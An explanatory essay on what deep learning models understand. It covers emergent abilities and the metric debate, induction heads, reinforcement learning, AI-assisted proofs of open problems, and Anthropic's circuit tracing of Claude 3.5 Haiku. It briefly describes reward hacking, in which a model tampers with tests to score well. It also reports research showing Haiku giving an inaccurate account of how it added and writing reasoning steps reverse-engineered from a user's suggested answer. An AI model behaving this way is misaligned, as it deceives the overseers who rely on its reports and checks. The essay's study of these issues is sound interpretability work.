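| Criterion | Othello-GPT: the board | Orbit network: positions | Orbit network: forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate model | Its activity encodes the board | It captures how positions follow one another | No sign of one |
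| No memorisation | It copes with an opening it never saw | It predicts new solar systems | It fails outside its examples |
| Stable links | Each token is a square | Each token is a range of positions | Fine-tuning supplies a link, but a poor one |
| Use of the model | Editing the board changes the moves | Its predictions are nearly perfect | Its predictions break Newton's law |

A system can meet these criteria and still fall well short of good science, which ideally derives many facts from a few explicit principles, as Newton did. Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep learning systems often do understand things, but in pieces. The hypothesis lists five kinds of fracture:

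- The network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject.
- It uses many local rules where a few general ones would do.
- A small change to the input can move it from one rule to another and cause a sudden failure.
- It relies on patterns that exist only in its training data.
- It mixes separate factors together, so that nobody can take them apart and reuse them.

Othello-GPT's second method for late positions seems to be of the second kind, and so do the orbit network's inconsistent forces. Freeborn treats the network's use of "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" as a mild case of the first kind. This seems too harsh, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players and are shorter to state in terms of "mine" and "yours", so the network's variables may be better than the researchers'.

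There are five kinds of fracture, so it would be hard to find a network with none. Freeborn agrees that most human understanding is similarly fractured. A physicist, for example, can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations. The hypothesis is more useful for explaining where the fractures come from. Gradient descent finds a patchwork of rules more easily than a single principle, and once the patchwork has made the loss small, little in the training pushes the network to replace it.

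Something besides fitting the data has to push a model toward learning the underlying rules. In modular addition it was weight decay, and in one of Freeborn's own experiments it was Freeborn, who supplied the idea of an elliptical orbit. Freeborn trained two systems on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data that Kepler used. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time, and it reproduced the observations without containing any orbit. The other had to express its predictions through an ellipse around the sun. It estimated that Mars takes 687.05 days to orbit the sun and that the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, is 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093.

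## Abilities that appear with scale, from arithmetic to proofs of open problems

Freeborn knew in advance that Mars moves in an ellipse, but the developers of a large language model usually have no known result to look for. They train the model to predict text and find out afterwards what it can do, and some of the results have surprised them.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these abilities. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' results.

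One example is addition. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 in several sizes and tested each with questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The version with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80% (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025).

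Another example is TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer questions truthfully. The smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher model did no better than chance. The largest version, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above chance.

Experts have misjudged what larger models could do. In one test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the design was at fault and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google later got well above chance without that change, using PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters.

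But these abilities don't depend only on size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two models more than twice as large did not. Better training data may be the reason.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then about

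p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, steady progress on each token looks like a leap when only perfect answers count:

| Chance that each token is right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The same formula makes GPT-3's addition look less sudden. If every answer had four digits and each digit were a token, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the three models got each digit right about 32%, 53% and 95% of the time. The largest model also had 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the scores don't show how accuracy changed between those two sizes.

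Small tests can also exaggerate a jump. If a model gets each of an answer's ten tokens right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test with 100 questions, it will usually score zero, the same as a model with no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

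Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. They found that the loss on six emergent tasks was already falling in models whose accuracy had not yet improved. But they thought strict scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. If there are two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51% on every question, its score goes from 0 to 100%. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, multiple choice and exact match. Several of these abilities disappeared in Google's LaMDA models when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the models' probabilities instead of their choices.

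Researchers could also create apparent jumps by changing how they scored a network. A small network that reads handwritten digits improves gradually as it grows, but it seems to acquire the ability suddenly if it gets credit only for reading a whole set of digits without a mistake.

### What a smoother metric leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that language models can't have any. They also say that the best metric depends on what people want. The strict score is the useful one for someone who needs correct sums, because a calculator that gets only 95% of digits right is of little use to them. The formula explains the jump from 11% to 90%, but the second model can still do a job that the first cannot.

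Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance on two large multiple-choice exams during training. One measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a perfect model scores 0. The Brier score, the accuracy and the probability of the right answer all began to improve only once the loss on ordinary text had dropped below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses only continuous measures, such as word length and the spread of the vocabulary, because of the metric objection. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same time.

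A task can even require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage, and it does show that an ability can depend on a threshold. But someone who knows the required number of layers can predict the threshold in advance, so the example supports only half of the original definition of emergence, the threshold but not the unpredictability.

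### Why a predictable loss doesn't predict abilities

The loss is predictable. Wei and colleagues note that researchers have fitted smooth curves to it across more than seven orders of magnitude of computing power. But those curves don't necessarily show what the next model will be able to do.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a new ability can barely change it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on such a token, while a model that can add has a loss of nearly 0. Learning to add would therefore reduce the average loss by only 0.000023, too little to see on a graph.

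A visible fall in the average loss can come from many different improvements. A model can lower its average by 0.01 if it lowers the loss by 1 on any 1% of tokens, whether they are in French verbs, computer code or football results. The loss curve predicts the total improvement but not which tokens the model will predict better.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews attempts to forecast abilities better. Some researchers translate the loss into expected scores on particular tests, and others measure easier tasks that tend to improve first. These forecasts can work, but the link between loss and ability can break down completely when a test differs from the training text. Average scores can also mislead, because as models grow, their scores on some questions fall and then rise, while on others they rise and then fall. These patterns can cancel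 out, so a test may seem to show no progress until one outweighs the other.

### What should count as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think both sides of the metric dispute are relying on the wrong evidence. Physicists describe water by its pressure and flow without tracking each molecule, and they call these properties emergent because the shorter description still predicts what the water will do. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden or surprising. On this view, a language model has an emergent ability only if the network has reorganised itself so that a simpler description of its workings is possible, and a graph of test scores can't show whether that has happened.

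Krakauer and colleagues add that the standard for emergence should be higher for a language model than for water. Water molecules are all alike and nobody trained them, so nobody built in the order in their behaviour. Training adjusts every parameter of a network individually, using a huge amount of human knowledge, so an impressive result might just reflect what the network was trained on. They also reject double descent as evidence of emergence, since ordinary linear regression shows it too.

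Berti and colleagues turn the idea into three questions. Does a simple circuit develop along with the ability? Does interfering with the circuit change the behaviour? Can someone who knows the circuit predict the behaviour without looking at the weights? Researchers have never tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's well-known list in this way. The network that learned modular addition would do well on all three questions, but it performed only that one task. A better test would be an ability that language models use all the time.

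### Induction heads

GPT-3's addition depended on in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt. The largest model got 80.4% of three-digit sums right when its prompt contained a few solved examples, but only 34.2% without them, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). The examples didn't change any of its parameters. Some researchers think that many supposedly emergent abilities are really improvements in this one skill.

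Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how in-context learning develops in 34 transformers at Anthropic. They measured it by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th, since a model that uses the earlier text should predict later tokens better. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

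During the same period, a mechanism called an induction head formed inside the networks. An attention head is a part of an attention layer that selects which earlier tokens to take information from. An induction head needs the help of another head in an earlier layer, and together they carry out a simple procedure:

1. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. In a text about Mrs Dursley, it marks "Dursley" with "Mrs".
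2. When "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head searches for a token with that mark and finds "Dursley".
3. It makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occur together in the training data, so it is more than a table of common phrases. It also explains a new mistake that Olsson and colleagues found when they tested the models on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, in which "Mrs Potter" appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". The models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

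Induction heads and better in-context learning could have appeared together by coincidence, so the researchers intervened. Models with a single layer never developed induction heads and never got much better at in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could carry out the induction procedure, one-layer models acquired both, and deeper models acquired both earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

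The evidence for large models is much weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models. They also had as few as 15 saved copies from a training run, so they could not time the changes precisely. Some other development might have produced both the heads and part of the improvement. But for small models, a sudden gain in ability has a mechanism that meets Berti and colleagues' tests quite well.

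Later work has made the formation of these heads more predictable. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a 2024 study of small transformers, shows that loss drops suddenly when the circuit forms. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer can move its parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the input length, so an input twice as long needs about four times as much training.

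A defender of the explanatory claim can fairly point out that text is full of repetition, so a thoughtful person might have predicted that fitting it would produce something that copies. But predicting that this skill would need two layers, arrive suddenly and make "Mrs Potter" harder requires knowing the mechanism. Muşat and colleagues could calculate when the skill would appear only because others had already discovered that mechanism.

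### Learning from scores

Induction heads form while a model learns to predict human-written text. Companies now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a person or program scores them. Berti and colleagues describe today's reasoning models as language models that have had this extra training and that search through possible solutions before they answer.

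The aim is to make the average score as high as possible:

average score = Σ P(answer) × score(answer)

Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 24 and gives the right answer, 408, 20% of the time. A program gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest version of the method, the training program changes each parameter after every attempt by

step size × score × slope of ln P(answer)

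A wrong attempt scores 0 and leaves the parameters unchanged, while a right attempt changes them exactly as if "408" had been the next token in a training text. About 20 of the first 100 attempts are right, and each makes the right answer more probable, so later attempts succeed more often. More refined versions compare each score with the average, so that bad attempts also become less probable.

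Each update still looks a lot like curve fitting, because the model is fitted to its own successes. Davis would say, correctly, that it is still function approximation. But here nobody supplies answers for the model to match, so the descriptive claim holds only if "data" can include examples produced by the training itself.

If three quarters of the texts on some question give the same wrong answer, a model trained to predict text gets the lowest loss by giving that answer a probability of three quarters. A model whose answers are scored correctly during training does best by always giving the right answer, even though most of the texts are wrong. It can therefore outperform the people who wrote its training data.

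The method can't teach a model that never finds the right answer, so the tiny success rates that Schaeffer and colleagues found with larger tests can matter a great deal. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a program can make 1,000 attempts and reinforce the one that worked. The scores must also measure the right thing. Otherwise a model can get a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests its code has to pass. This is called reward hacking, and Berti and colleagues list it among the harmful behaviours of these models.

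Training on human feedback can also partly substitute for size. Wei and colleagues mention a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained this way, and people rated its answers above those of much larger models.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics suits automatic scoring because a computer can check a proof. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013. A proof in Lean must state every definition and step, and the program rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones.

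The formula p^L shows why this helps. If a model gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time, a 1,000-step proof will be correct only about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker rejects each bad step immediately and the model tries that step again, errors no longer accumulate, and the model needs only about 1,010 tries at single steps to finish the proof. In practice, finding a proof is far harder than this because a step can be valid and lead nowhere.

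In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. Pagel counted 13 for 2026, all with AI, though they seem to include a candidate physical theory as well as proofs.

In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved a stronger result.

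The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude and announced on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which become rarer among larger numbers but follow no obvious pattern. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis limits the error in this estimate to about 550 at one million, and the limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

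MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Pagel says that in such systems generally, many AI agents try different strategies in parallel, break the problem into smaller claims and abandon dead ends, while other agents supervise them.

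Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians used several checkers to confirm that every step is valid. Lean can't check whether a definition means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to compare the theorem in the code with the one Riemann had in mind, as Yates (2026) explained on the day of the announcement in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis.

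### What the proofs mean for the limit claim

The limit claim, that a model can't discover anything beyond the patterns in its data, is now false for mathematics. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. The pattern in the known cases didn't provide one either. People had checked the first 12 trillion cases by computer, and a good curve fitter would have predicted that the next would agree, but no number of examples proves a statement about infinitely many cases.

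Pagel writes that mathematicians had expected both of the disproved conjectures, the Erdős conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, to be true. A model that could only repeat the prevailing opinion in its training data would also have predicted that they were true.

The proofs probably recombine known mathematics that was in the training data, but human mathematicians work that way too. If "the patterns in the data" include everything that anyone could derive from published mathematics, then the claim that models are limited to those patterns doesn't rule out much.

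A better reply is that Claude did not do this alone. Alpöge chose the direction, the agents made many attempts, and Lean rejected the bad ones. The limit claim is about fitted models, and a fitted model was only one part of the system. But search and checking can't account for most of the achievement. If each of 1,000 steps had only ten plausible moves, there would be 10^1,000 possible proofs, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Something had to propose moves worth checking, and apart from Alpöge's guidance, that was the model.

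Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on what the word means. Pagel says that people still debate whether such systems reason exactly as a mathematician does, but that they are certainly doing more than fancy arithmetic.

The part of the limit claim about causes is unaffected. A mathematical proof follows from axioms, so a system can find and check one without observing anything. But even the best theorem prover in the world could not determine from Pearl's hospital table whether the drug works. The same limit applies to physics. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, developed over months with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A proof checker could find errors in its mathematics, but testing whether it describes the universe requires observations.

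### A proof that nobody understands

Many mathematicians were unhappy about the Riemann proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". No human has read the whole Lean proof either, which would take 32 years at one line a minute without breaks.

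In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that something like this should not count as a proof at all. They say a proof has traditionally given mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without trusting anybody, because each of them could in principle go through it and see why the theorem is true. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the standard explanation of their authority was that someone could always convert them into complete formal ones, so formal proof came to look like the ideal. Now that AI produces formal proofs in bulk, De Toffoli and Duede think it is clear that mathematicians also wanted something else. By their definition, a proof has to be intelligible, and people must be able to share it and gain insight from it.

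This is a good account of what is missing. Almost nobody thought the Riemann hypothesis was false, so learning that it is true was the least interesting part, as Pagel says. The proof presumably contains links between different areas of mathematics, which would be much more valuable, but nobody knows where they are in its 17 million lines. "Empty" is still too strong, because mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the conclusions of those theorems are now established.

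But this objection is about what people have gained, so it doesn't support the claim about a limit on what a model can do. Even if we follow De Toffoli and Duede and reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people understand, Claude and Alpöge still produced a valid derivation that nobody had found in 167 years.

Krakauer and colleagues' distinction between capability and intelligence bears on both questions. They compare language models to calculators, which do a great deal without having any general ideas, and say that a good mathematician does "more with less" by explaining many things with a few concepts. The length of the 17-million-line proof is only weak evidence against intelligence in this sense, because Lean requires every detail that a human author would leave out. Alpöge's account also suggests that at least one important idea came from Claude. The code is public and every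 step is valid, but finding out whether a few general ideas or a vast number of special tricks produced it would require extracting them from the proof or studying what happens inside the model.

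## What tracing one language model's computation revealed

Tests can show which problems a model like Claude solves, but not how. They also cover only a sample of the model's behaviour. If a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss the failure about nine times out of ten, but users sending ten million prompts will encounter it about 1,000 times. Someone who knew the mechanism behind the failure could explain it and work out which untested prompts would trigger it. They might also predict how a future model would fail.

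Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made this case for mechanistic interpretability early on, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped that people could then explain known safety problems, find unknown ones and anticipate those of models not yet built. They could reverse-engineer only transformers with at most two attention layers and no ordinary layers of neurons, whereas GPT-3 had 96 layers and both kinds of component.

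*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a longer list of aims: to monitor models for signs of dangerous reasoning, change their mechanisms, predict their behaviour in new situations, improve their training, and learn from them things that people don't yet know, for example about how proteins fold. By the paper's definition, people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. The chess player wanted this kind of understanding of her opponent, and a plausible story about a network can fail to provide it.

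Two months later, Anthropic's researchers published their attempt to trace what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

### Fitting a readable copy

The researchers first needed units that people can understand, and they chose features rather than single neurons. A feature is a property of the input or of the intended output that a network represents internally, such as "this is about Texas" or "the next word should be a number". Many single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers assumed that the model spreads its features over many neurons.

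A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It can show what a layer represents, but not how the layer computes it. A transcoder receives what goes into a layer of neurons and learns to reproduce what comes out, so its features can take the neurons' place. Ameisen and colleagues used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. They trained it to minimise

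Σ (reproduced output − real output)² + λ × Σ tanh(c × size × activity)

The first sum measures how badly the features reproduce the work of the neurons. The second has a term for every feature. A feature's activity is how strongly it responds, and its size is the length of its vector of output weights. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features, and training favours a few strong features over many weak ones. With λ = 1, two features with a value of 3 inside the brackets add 1.99 to the penalty, while twenty features with a value of 0.3 add 5.83, although the values total 6 in both cases.

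This is also curve fitting, with an error term and a penalty, as in ridge regression. The researchers examined one fitted function by fitting another, so they faced the familiar problem that two functions can agree on the training data and differ elsewhere.

The researchers' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token. Its error was 21.7% after adjusting for the size of the outputs, so it missed a substantial part of what the neurons did. The researchers named each feature by reading the passages that activated it most strongly and checking which words it made more likely.

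### Drawing and testing the graph

Putting the features in place of the neurons gives a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement matched the original's next token in only half of the test cases, though the test left out easy tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore corrected the copy for each prompt they studied. They copied the original model's attention on that prompt and held it fixed, and they added back whatever the features had failed to reproduce, as an unlabelled "error". The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

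An attribution graph is a diagram of how this copy processes a prompt. Its points are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. The strength of a line between two features is the activity of the first multiplied by the weight that connects them. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The total input is the sum of all such contributions.

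Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so a program prunes the graph by estimating how much each point influences the answer. Suppose that "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies half of the input to the answer "Austin". That path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the influence of "Texas". If "Texas" also has a direct line to the answer worth 0.1, its total influence is 0.3. The program then removes the least influential points. Typically, the remaining tenth still explains about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

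These features come from the study's first example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which may be a memorised association.

The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by intervening in the original, as others had done with Othello-GPT. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California.

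### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two main paths in parallel. One path leads from features for the approximate size of each number to a feature for sums near 92. The other leads from features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to a feature for that pair of digits, and then to one for "the sum ends in 5". Neither path alone determines the answer, but together they give 95.

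Two numbers from 0 to 99 can form only 10,000 sums, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot how each feature responded to all of them. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Similarly, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. The model answered 91 instead, so the explanation is good but not exact.

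The feature for the digits 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no written sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so that volume came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two nines, the model predicted 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45.

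Somebody who knew only that Haiku was fitted to text would have had little reason to expect that it adds numbers along two parallel paths, or that one component helps with both arithmetic and journal citations. They might instead have guessed that it had memorised a table of sums or learned the method taught in schools. The component's reuse is also evidence against the idea that the model stores a separate pattern for each kind of text.

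The result is still partly consistent with the curve-fitting description. Other researchers had already called language models' arithmetic a "bag of heuristics", and Ameisen and colleagues largely agree. They found several rules of thumb that support one another, including a memorised table for single digits, rather than "a coherent procedural program".

The network's arithmetic explains why it needs something like the table. A single feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, for the same reason that no single weighted sum can compute exclusive-or. One feature therefore can't detect sums of 5 by itself, and the network needs an intermediate step. We can't predict from this which step training will produce. The small networks that learned modular addition, for example, used rotations instead of a table.

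### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The researchers also gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

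When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also activated a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". The same changes at other tokens had no effect on the last word. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like", and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed that part of the line.

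In 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. A verse about moonlight gained "a lone white rabbit", and one about rain ended with "a timid hare". The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack the features needed to detect the plan.

The researchers knew Haiku's architecture and training objective but still guessed wrong about whether it plans its rhymes. This is evidence against the view that such knowledge explains what a model does, though perhaps they knew enough to guess correctly. Later layers can use attention to fetch information from the line break, so the loss on "rabbit" depends partly on what the model computed there. Backpropagation therefore adjusts the calculations at one token to improve predictions many tokens later.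 Planning can also help the model predict the middle of a line, because human poets often choose their rhymes in advance.

A model trained to predict the next word can look more than one word ahead, and the training objective explains why planning would be useful. But one could not infer from the objective that Haiku would keep two candidates or store them at the line break.

### The model's account of its own addition

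After Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. Its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features for rough size and last digit as before, which did not match the method in the reply.

The curve-fitting description explains this very well. Haiku's training text must contain many explanations of how people add and none of how Haiku adds, so the school method is the most likely answer when Haiku is asked how it added. Lindsey and colleagues similarly explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate process, with no explanation to imitate.

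The mismatch makes it harder to learn about a model by asking it. The reasoning a model writes out before its answer can be similarly misleading. In another example, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the researchers found that it had got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. When they changed the user's answer, Haiku changed its written steps to reach the new one. When the problem required the square root of 64, which is much easier, Haiku correctly worked it out as 8 whatever the user suggested.

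Models' reports about themselves are sometimes right. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected the internal pattern for a known concept into models and asked them about their internal states. The models sometimes noticed the concept and named it correctly, but people would still need to look inside a model to know which of its reports to believe.

### What the graphs leave out

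The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experienced person can often spot the main steps in a graph within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, but testing that picture takes longer.

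The errors can hide the important part of a calculation. In one case, the researchers gave Haiku a request for harmful software with the letters scrambled, and it refused. Nearly all the points on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Because the method holds attention fixed, its graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. An induction head performs that missing step. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, lists a July 2025 method that adds explanations of attention to the graphs.

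A graph can also be wrong about the steps it includes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but they diverged considerably over further layers. The labels can be wrong too. From text examples alone, the researchers had thought that the feature for the digits 6 and 9 was for any sum that ends in 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could plot every sum, which nobody can do for a feature such as one for refusing requests.

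These problems weaken any general conclusion more than they weaken the individual findings. One successful swap of Texas for California is good evidence that Haiku can use an intermediate step. But a selection of successes doesn't show how much of its computation follows steps that people could understand, and neither do the failures, as with the microprocessor.

### Replications and a disagreement about addition

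Anthropic released software for making these graphs in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In August, researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reported that several groups had reproduced many of the findings, though mostly on small models, where the mechanisms were often less interesting. Goodfire used its own version of the method to study how GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, judges whether one number is greater than another. Goodfire considers the method validated but saw hints that different sparse copies may break up a mechanism in different ways.

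The joint report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others adds two cautions that apply to the addition example. A graph records one calculation, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The transcoder can also "shatter" a pattern that extends over many inputs. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix, a corkscrew shape, and add them by trigonometry, but graphs of the same task contain tables of digit pairs.

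Ameisen and colleagues think that the two descriptions largely fit together, with the features as rougher and finer versions of the trigonometric method. If so, Haiku may have something more like a general method than the graphs suggest, and the "bag of heuristics" may partly be a product of the tracing tool. This weakens the best evidence for the curve-fitting view in the addition study. The traced mechanism is also not a settled account of how Haiku adds, although neither version involves carrying a 1.

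Researchers have begun to use language models for some of the manual work. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) describes a program that gives a model the feature descriptions and has it group the features. The program found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, warn that even short prompts still produce graphs with thousands of points, and that automatic labels are often not tested by intervention.

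### Words that a model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes another way to look inside a model, without a transcoder. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers look for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later.

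To find these patterns, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activity at one layer would change the activity at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones. They average these slopes over 1,000 texts, so that effects specific to one context mostly cancel out. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such slopes. It turns the activity at a layer into a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model just counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness". The lens works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

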